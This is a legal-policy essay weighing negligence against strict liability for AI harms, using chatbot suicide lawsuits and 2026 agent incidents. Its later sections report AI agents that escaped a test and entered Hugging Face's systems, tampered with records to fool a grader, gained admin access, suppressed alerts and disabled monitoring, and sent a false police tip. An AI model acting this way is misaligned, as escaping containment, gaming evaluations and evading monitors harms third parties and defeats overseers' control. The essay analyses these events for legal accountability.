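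A privilege that shields risk research from disclosure would hurt victims more under negligence, because they need the company's documents to prove carelessness. Under strict liability they would need those documents mainly to prove causation and seek punitive damages. A legislature worried about discouraging risk research could therefore combine strict liability with a privilege for the research, as long as victims could still obtain the logs of what an agent did.

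Reporting duties, by contrast, force companies to disclose information. Kahn reports that after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House ordered frontier companies to report any known rogue-agent incidents immediately and help repair the damage. State laws also require some reports, but a company that has not looked for incidents has none to report.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example where victims can trace only 30% of the harm, doubling the damages would raise the cost of skipping the study from $3 million to $6 million, so the developer would do the study. If victims could trace only 10%, damages would have to be more than five times the harm. He also suggests penalties for developers that do not hire independent investigators, and personal liability for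 their directors after a catastrophe. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and would have the law require developers to investigate their risks while outsiders check the work. He is probably right about harms that victims can rarely trace.

### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

In the earlier example, a release would earn its developer $50 million but carry $60 million in safety spending and expected harm. Strict liability stops that release, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But the release might also bring $30 million of benefits to people who don't pay the developer, such as patients whose doctors learn from research done with the model. Its benefits would then total $80 million and its costs $60 million, so stopping it would cost society $20 million.

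Subsidies and damage caps are two possible answers. The table compares a $15 million grant for releasing the model with a $500 million cap on damages for the $1,000 million accident. It counts the grant as a transfer and leaves out the cost of raising the money.

| Rule | What the developer does | Society's gain if nobody else benefits | Society's gain if others benefit by $30m |
|---|---|---|---|
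| Strict liability | Does not release | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability with grant | Spends $40m on safety and releases | –$10m | $20m |
| Strict liability with cap | Spends $20m on safety and releases | –$20m | $10m |
| Negligence | Spends $40m on safety and releases | –$10m | $20m |

A grant is the best option for a government that can identify the outside benefit, because the government can pay only for releases that deserve one. The cap is the worst option because, like limited assets, it weakens the incentive to take care. A cap works better when precautions are compulsory. If a regulator required the $40 million of safety spending and the law capped damages at $400 million, the developer's total cost would be $48 million and it would release the model with adequate precautions.

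Vaccines are the usual example of a valuable product that liability drove from the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation programme. Ball reports estimates that about 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. But drug regulators had already examined the vaccines, so limiting the manufacturers' liability left in place a safeguard that has no equivalent for frontier models.

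Weil argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, developers will have strong reasons to invest even after paying for the harm they cause. This argument is persuasive for the industry as a whole but not for each product. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may still drop a medical service that earns little if it must pay for the harm that service causes.

The problem is most acute for individual answers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose that a good answer is worth $1 to the user, earns the developer 2 cents and carries 10 cents of expected harm, because a few users will take an overdose. A strictly liable developer would train its model to refuse, and the grant for releasing the model would not change that decision.

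Limiting strict liability to harm to third parties would avoid this case. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Liability for AI Harms* introduced Weil as more interested in the risk to third parties than in changing how companies serve customers with products such as AI doctors. The limit would not solve the problem of code that most users want for good reasons but a few will use to attack someone else.

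Negligence can also suppress useful products. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, makes this point about false and defamatory statements by AI models. Jurors may find even the best possible design unreasonable because it failed to prevent some of these statements, and defending the design would be expensive. The advantage of negligence in the table therefore depends on judges dismissing weak claims early, which Ramakrishnan thinks they should often do.

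### Open models

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back or see how people use them. Ball argues that any liability rule would amount to strict liability for such a developer, because it could always have been more careful by keeping the weights private. That follows only if courts ignore the reasons for publishing. In favor of publishing, a court could count independent safety research, users' privacy, competition and the help that a hacking model gives defenders. It could also count drawbacks. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that rivals abroad can use open models to save years of work and billions of dollars. They also reject the simple division between open and closed models, because a company can publish some components and withhold others.

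Some open-source developers assume that giving software away protects them from lawsuits. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces that idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from tort claims. Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) would hold open and proprietary models to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. Both are right that a free model can injure a stranger as badly as a paid one. Their arguments refute the case for a special exemption, but do not show that a publisher who took reasonable care should have to pay damages.

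Kahn lists a decline in open-source development among the possible drawbacks of strict liability. Ramakrishnan's work suggests that strict liability could instead encourage open-source development. A company that hosts its own model can keep logs of who used it, but victims of an attack will often be unable to prove that the attacker used a particular published model.

Suppose a hosted model has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 million loss, and victims could prove its role 90% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9 million. Publishing the weights doubles the risk to 2% but cuts the chance of proof to 30%, so the developer expects to pay only $6 million. If it would earn the same either way, strict liability favours the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, the developer would pay no damages if it hosted the model carefully, but would expect to pay $6 million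 if it carelessly published the weights, so it would host the model. Strict liability would also favour hosting if victims could prove a published model's role more than 45% of the time. Better methods for identifying which model wrote an attacker's code would therefore strengthen the case for strict liability.

Developers should not be liable for every change that other people make to their models. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that gets a copy of a model's weights under a commercial agreement with the developer, carelessly adapts the model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. He sees no good reason to make the original developer pay unless it had grounds to distrust the university. Much the same applies when someone downloads published weights and adapts them badly. Removing a model's safeguards is different, because developers know that users do it. It would be sensible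 to hold the original developer responsible for dangers that were already in the model, including those that easy tampering would expose, but not for abilities that someone else added. If the developer tested the model with its safeguards removed before release, courts could use the results to check which dangers were already there. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that cloud providers and the businesses that deploy a model may share responsibility too, which is harder to divide when the model is open.

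The ARCH Act would end strict liability for published weights after five years. In practice, a developer's exposure may shrink sooner. Once several free models can do the same thing, the developer can argue that its model did not cause the harm because the attacker would have used another one. If competitors need 18 months to catch up, most of the developer's exposure falls within those 18 months. A fixed limit still helps insurers and small developers to plan. Congress set a longer limit for small aircraft in 1994, barring most lawsuits over those more than 18 years old, but aircraft stay in service for decades and few people will want a five-year-old model.

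### Customers, small rivals and China

Kahn also mentions a worry that strict liability would push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Suppose a travel company's careless use of a model causes $3 million of harm a year, and the developer has to pay for it. If the developer could run the same service with only $1 million of harm, it would save $2 million a year in liability by replacing its customer. Contracts that made the travel company pay for its own mistakes would remove that incentive, but the ARCH Act would void such contracts for the catastrophes it covers.

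In other industries, some companies did the opposite and handed dangerous work to smaller firms, which bore the liability. AI companies' choice will probably depend on whether developers remain liable for what their customers do.

Another concern is that only large firms would survive. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, complains that audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take time and money that large companies can spare more easily than small ones. That is an argument against regulating development, and the guide favours using existing liability law against harmful uses. Strict liability by itself requires no audits, and a startup with few assets would avoid paying most of a large judgment. Small firms would suffer mainly if the law also required insurance. Without that requirement, the largest firms would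 carry the heaviest burden.

As for China, Ball warns that every month matters in AI development and that one bad ruling could delay American companies by far more than a month. Paying damages is unlikely to delay them that much. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report that large American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, and damages of $1 billion a year would add about 0.14% to that. Long delays to releases would matter more, but a court applying a negligence standard could require those too.

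The disadvantage is more serious for open models, because an American victim could rarely collect from a Chinese company that had merely published its weights. A treaty under which both countries enforced each other's tort judgments would help, but Weil concedes it may not be feasible.

### Frazier and Weil on whether the courts are ready

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, argued against relying heavily on tort law for now. Norms about AI are still forming, he wrote, and judges without technical training could shape its development in unintended ways. State enforcers may also lack expertise, and qualified auditors are scarce. Legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states, with undefined terms such as "unreasonable risk". Large companies could hire lawyers to follow all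 these rules, but small ones could not. Frazier wanted Congress to prevent fifty separate regimes. The House had just passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it a few weeks later.

Weil replied eight days after Frazier's article appeared that tort rules are already similar across states because they share a common-law tradition. In his view, strict liability avoids the patchwork entirely because companies have no compliance steps that could differ from state to state. He would accept a federal liability law, but he thought the moratorium would leave no accountability for AI risks because Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws.

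Frazier's doubts about judges are mostly an argument against negligence, although causation could require expert evidence under either standard. Weil goes too far in saying that the patchwork of state rules would disappear. New Jersey's bill protects chatbot users and Rhode Island's protects strangers, so a developer would have to estimate its liability under each. But it could still use one model in every state, and would probably make that model safe enough for the strictest large state. This is a problem only if that state's rule is too strict.

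### Ball's doubts about tort law

Ball mainly objects to holding developers liable when customers misuse AI. He compares AI to electricity, railways and telephone networks, whose providers rarely have to pay when a customer uses the service to commit a crime. In his thought experiment, humans are still apes when someone discovers a spring whose water gives them full intelligence. A company selling the water would soon go out of business if it had to pay for everything that anyone later did with that intelligence.

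The comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a telephone company, can help write the fraudster's script. Ball also acknowledges that many of these older industries are heavily regulated, so they are better examples of replacing liability with regulation than of doing without both. His objection does not extend to the freight company's case. He writes that a developer could and likely should be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, and even his certification plan would not block such claims.

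He also complains that juries award very different sums for similar injuries and that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm. Strict liability would shorten arguments about care, but it would make the problem of whom plaintiffs sue worse if each company had to pay the full damages.

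In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that innovation flourishes where the law limits liability, citing COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rockets. The rocket example only partly supports his argument, because federal law requires the companies involved in a launch to waive claims against one another but also requires the launch company to carry insurance for injuries to outsiders. Research on other industries has found that liability sometimes discourages innovation and sometimes encourages it.

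Ball would let contracts divide most of the risk between developers and their customers, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, in return for protection from tort claims. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, whom another commenter calls Cullen, objected that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. He wrote that leaving the loss with the stranger is also a policy choice, and that if lawsuits cost too much, it would be better to make them cheaper.

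Ball replied that harm to completely uninvolved people is probably rare, that studies cast doubt on whether liability makes companies more careful, and that randomly chosen juries should not settle highly technical questions. The studies of fuel tanks and toxic pollution suggest that companies do respond when they expect to pay, but give weaker evidence that they respond to the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ball's contracts could include compensation for strangers, but the strangers would have no say in the terms, so legislators would have to set a minimum. Legislators would then again have to decide whether a careful developer should pay.

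## How would each standard decide the lawsuits and incidents seen so far?

Negligence and strict liability would lead to the same result in many of the cases so far, because a developer that carelessly caused harm is liable under either. The results would differ if the developer had taken reasonable care and its model still caused harm. American courts have rarely had to choose between the two standards. Eastland found in October 2026 that few precedents showed how careful AI companies must be, and one of the most detailed rulings came in a case that settled before trial.

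### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court, claiming both negligence and strict product liability. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims.

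Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained about ideas that the characters expressed. The mushroom encyclopedia case had drawn a similar line between a thing and the ideas in it. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because the company's training choices help produce the words. A parent could describe the same conversation as a harmful idea or as the output of a system built to keep children talking, and a lawyer who wants strict liability will choose the second.

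The negligence claims also went ahead. Conway reasoned that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which the company was in a position to control. She kept Google in the case partly because it had allegedly made a component of the app. The same theory could apply to developers whose models run inside other companies' apps. At that stage she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. A ruling that it was protected could have defeated much of the case under both standards.

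A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or the company was careless. Other courts may follow her reasoning but do not have to. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

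Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their main claims are that ChatGPT's design was unsafe and that its warnings were inadequate, and they bring each claim under both standards.

| Complaint | What the parents must prove under negligence | What they must prove under strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
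| Unsafe design | OpenAI did not take reasonable care in designing ChatGPT, and this caused the death | ChatGPT is a product and its design caused the death; OpenAI must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks |
| Inadequate warnings | A reasonable company would have warned of the danger, and a warning would have prevented the death | ChatGPT is a product, and it lacked a warning about a danger that was known or scientifically knowable, which would have prevented the death |

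The allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week is central to the negligence claims. It matters less to the strict liability claims, because a thoroughly tested chatbot can still be defective. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. In a California product case, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would find that hard to show, since teenagers often confide in chatbots.

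*Raine* had produced no reported verdict by early December 2026. In the same court, Judge Ethan Schulman is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, most of them for negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the families will have to prove carelessness. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product and that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in it.

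One of the 33 cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI could have prevented this behavior with a known safeguard, jurors could find the omission careless or the design defective, and the family would win under either standard. The standards would lead to different results only if OpenAI had used every reasonable safeguard and the model still behaved this way. The negligence claim would then fail, but the family might still show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

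### A shooting, and nine states

A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, the negligence claim will end before anyone examines how careful OpenAI was.

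Strict liability might not help her much. She would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect, and not only the gunman's own decision, caused her injury. A rule like the one in Rhode Island's bill would not cover her case, because it excludes harm that the user intended.

State governments have relied on a wider mix of claims. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. In a deception case the court asks whether those claims were true, so the result could depend on what a developer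 said about its precautions rather than on how careful it was.

### What the agents did in 2026

The eight states also complain about "rogue" agents, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests them. The best-known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Lopez (2026) reports in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that about 700 agents took part. They were trying to do well on a benchmark whose tasks were often impossible, and they tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader.

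| Incident | Known harm | How the developer found out | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents entered working systems and took answers to a benchmark | Hugging Face told it, days after the attack | The public, on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents enter other organisations | Some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses | Not known for every case | Dozens of affected organisations |
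| Anthropic agent fills in US visa applications | None known, as the forms were incomplete | Apparently by searching old logs | The government, months later |
| Anthropic agent sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | None known, as the police system flagged the tip as spam | Apparently by searching old logs | The authorities, months later |

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Earlier cases involved the RubyGems software repository, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites and, in one case, gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems.

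Kahn reports that Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip in October 2026 and described the agent as a "non-frontier research agent". A law that covered only frontier models might therefore not have applied to either incident. Later that month, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Claude had got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

### Who has sued over the agents

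Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September 2026 (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

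In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The statute lets private plaintiffs obtain court orders and get their own money back, but not damages.

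California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the same statute and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. It wants a court order, the profits OpenAI made from the conduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $1.75 million if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, or $200,000 if it counted each of the 80 losses of control. Either sum is trivial for OpenAI, so the order and the claim on its profits matter more.

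Under public nuisance law, OpenAI's liability might still depend on how careful it was. When California counties sued makers of lead paint, a state appeals court required proof that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint for indoor use, a standard closer to recklessness than to strict liability. A court might require less proof of fault from OpenAI's accusers because OpenAI's own agents entered other people's systems.

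None of these cases is a claim by Hugging Face for its losses, which is where the choice between standards would matter most.

### Four tests for the Hugging Face attack

Suppose Hugging Face spent $1 million restoring altered data and $2 million checking systems that turned out to be untouched. These figures are invented. The table assumes a court would treat altered data as damaged property, which is not certain.

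| Test | Facts that would matter most | Who must prove them | What Hugging Face could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | What OpenAI's managers knew about earlier escapes before the attack | Hugging Face | $1m, and possibly punitive damages |
| Negligence | What containment and monitoring OpenAI had, and what a reasonable developer would have added | Hugging Face | $1m |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whether a high risk of physical harm remains despite reasonable care, and how common such tests are | Hugging Face, with the judge deciding whether the activity qualifies | $1m |
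| Strict liability for an agent's conduct | Whether the agents were OpenAI's, and whether a human who did the same would have committed a tort | Hugging Face | Up to $3m, depending on the tort |

Hugging Face might not recover the $2 million under the first three tests because it may count as purely economic loss. California's highest court rejected claims for such losses in 2019, in a case about a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses that had lost customers could not sue for negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that checking its systems was part of repairing the damage, and a court might let it recover some of the cost.

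Under a recklessness standard, the case against OpenAI would depend on when it learned that its agents were escaping. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, and the figure of 80 losses of control seems to support that. If managers knew in June that agents kept escaping and ran the test anyway, a jury could find that they consciously disregarded the risk. If OpenAI found most of the escapes by searching its logs after July, the number is evidence of poor monitoring, which suggests negligence.

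Hugging Face would also need stronger proof to win punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and someone senior at the company must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Much of the evidence would be in internal messages. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

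Under negligence, the slow detection is the most damaging fact for OpenAI. The hypothetical developer in the freight company's case had human monitors and took every precaution that the leading companies take, but OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from the victim. If ordinary monitoring would have stopped the agents after six hours, it would have prevented 90% of the 60-hour intrusion. Hugging Face would still need to show that its losses came from the later hours, since agents can do a lot of damage in six hours.

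An OpenAI spokesperson said that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's late discovery of its own incidents also suggests that slow detection was common. But under the tugboat case, a jury could still find that the whole industry was too slow to install adequate monitoring.

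Hugging Face might not need to explain exactly what went wrong inside OpenAI to prove negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company for more than two days looks similar. On the facts reported so far, Hugging Face would have a good chance of proving negligence, and a better chance than the freight company.

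Under the test for abnormally dangerous activities, OpenAI's argument that every major lab faces the same problem would hurt it, because a risk shared by every major lab may be one that care cannot remove. In October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI could use that report to argue that more monitoring would not have stopped the attack, but Hugging Face could use it to show that the danger remains even when a developer is careful.

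The plaintiffs have the opposite problem. California alleges that OpenAI lacked necessary safeguards, which suggests that better ones would have worked. The four advocacy groups allege that no reliable method of control exists. They cite a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A plaintiff can argue both positions as alternatives, but a judge who believes better safeguards would have worked has little reason to apply strict liability.

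The harm at Hugging Face also makes strict liability harder to argue. Porcaro, who supports applying the doctrine to AI, called the data known to be compromised by late July "fairly benign". A judge would consider the harm such tests could cause as well as the harm this one caused, but the physical danger would be easier to see if the agents had entered a hospital's systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful.

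**Strict liability for an agent's conduct.** This rule doesn't exist in American law yet, although LASST's argument comes close to it. Hugging Face would have to show that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a tort, but it would not need to examine OpenAI's precautions.

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that sending unwanted emails through a company's computers was not a trespass, because the emails did not damage the system or impair how it worked. An agent that only read a file might escape liability under that reasoning. But a California computer crime statute lets a system's owner sue an intruder, and expressly covers the reasonable cost of checking whether anything was altered. A human intruder could therefore owe the full $3 million. A new law on agents would need to state whether claims under that statute count as torts.

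Some scholars would apply different liability rules to different kinds of AI agent. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, based on medieval English animal law. They sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. In their scheme, a city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, a system that controls a car is like a pit bull, an openly released model that thousands of people have modified is like a fox, and a dangerous agent that nobody controls is like a wolf.

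Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf problem. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, points out that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. Lopez is right about this case. The agents were out of control, but their owner was easy to identify and had plenty of money. But if an agent copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills, neither negligence nor strict liability would compensate a victim who could not find out where it came from.

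Animal law also suggests a compromise. Traditionally, a dog's owner was strictly liable for a bite only if the owner already knew the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for agents would apply negligence to a developer's first escape and strict liability to later ones. OpenAI could then have to pay for the next attack whatever precautions it took, but the rule would give developers an incentive not to look for earlier escapes.

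### Why hacking law does not fill the gap

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, the company could have sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The act lets victims recover the cost of responding to an attack and assessing the damage, so it would cover the $2 million that negligence law may not. But it applies to someone who accesses a computer "intentionally" and without authorisation.

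The agents seem to have pursued their target deliberately, but the law does not treat them as persons or employees, so a court has no established way to attribute their aims to OpenAI. A corporation can be guilty because of what its employees intended, but apparently no OpenAI employee chose Hugging Face as a target or knew what the agents were doing. A prosecutor could try to show that managers believed an attack was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out, but that requires much more than proof of poor monitoring.

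Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent, but negligence law may not cover most of its loss. Hacking law covers the loss but requires intent. According to Stanciuc, Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. That warning is too pessimistic where a developer was careless and damaged property, but it is accurate for a careful developer and for many purely financial losses.

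Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the intent requirement was written for human perpetrators, Roll Call reports. He was more hopeful about the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and about tort law, which he called flexible enough for new situations. He still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

### The administration's reliance on liability

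The Trump administration wants to rely on liability for much of what new rules would otherwise do. Eastland reports that the president has gone further than his advisers, saying that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. The department would face the same problem of intent. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A court cannot award damages for breaking a moral promise, but a plaintiff could cite the commitments as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

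After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's AI task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". It did not say what would happen to a company that disobeyed. Kahn considers the warning the closest the administration had come to giving AI companies an order.

Prompt reports would help liability work, because victims cannot sue over an intrusion they never hear about, but they would not decide whether a careful developer has to pay. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, a Law360 commentary, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. The administration has not answered that question.

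Calo, who is less worried than Weil, told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His claim is more plausible for monitoring, which a court can check, than for research into why agents cheat.

### Where the two standards agree

The next table compares ordinary negligence with strict liability, which applies to a defective product in the chatbot cases and to the agent's conduct in the agent cases. The exercise class incident took place in Australia and was reported by Axios. A user asked an agent to get him into a full class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

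| Case | Does the developer pay under negligence? | Does it pay under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine*, if skipped tests would have prevented the death | Yes | Yes, if ChatGPT is a product and was defective |
| *Raine*, if OpenAI took reasonable care | No | Possibly, if ChatGPT is a product and was still defective |
| Hugging Face, if ordinary monitoring would have prevented the damage | Yes, for damaged property | Yes, and perhaps for the cost of checking its systems |
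| Hugging Face, if OpenAI took reasonable care | No | Yes |
| Florida State University shooting | Only if OpenAI owed the victims a duty and was careless | Only if a defect in ChatGPT helped cause the shooting |
| Exercise class | Only if the developer was careless and the lost place counts as a legal injury | Yes, if the conduct would be a tort and the user could not have foreseen it |
| Visa applications and police tip | No | No |

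Under negligence, OpenAI and Hugging Face would spend most of the case arguing over which of the two Hugging Face rows is true, using records that OpenAI holds. Under strict liability for an agent's conduct, Hugging Face would be paid in both rows, so it would have a stronger position in settlement talks than under negligence, even if OpenAI had been careless.

The person who lost a place in the exercise class suffered too little harm to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile under either standard. If agents did this often, a penalty paid to the state or a claim on behalf of many people would be more realistic.

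The false murder tip might have cost nothing only because the police system flagged it. If detectives had spent $20,000 investigating it, the city probably could not have recovered the money from the developer under either standard. American courts generally do not let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services such as policing from the person who made them necessary, unless a statute allows it. A legislature that wants developers to pay for false reports by their agents would have to provide for that separately, whichever standard it chose.
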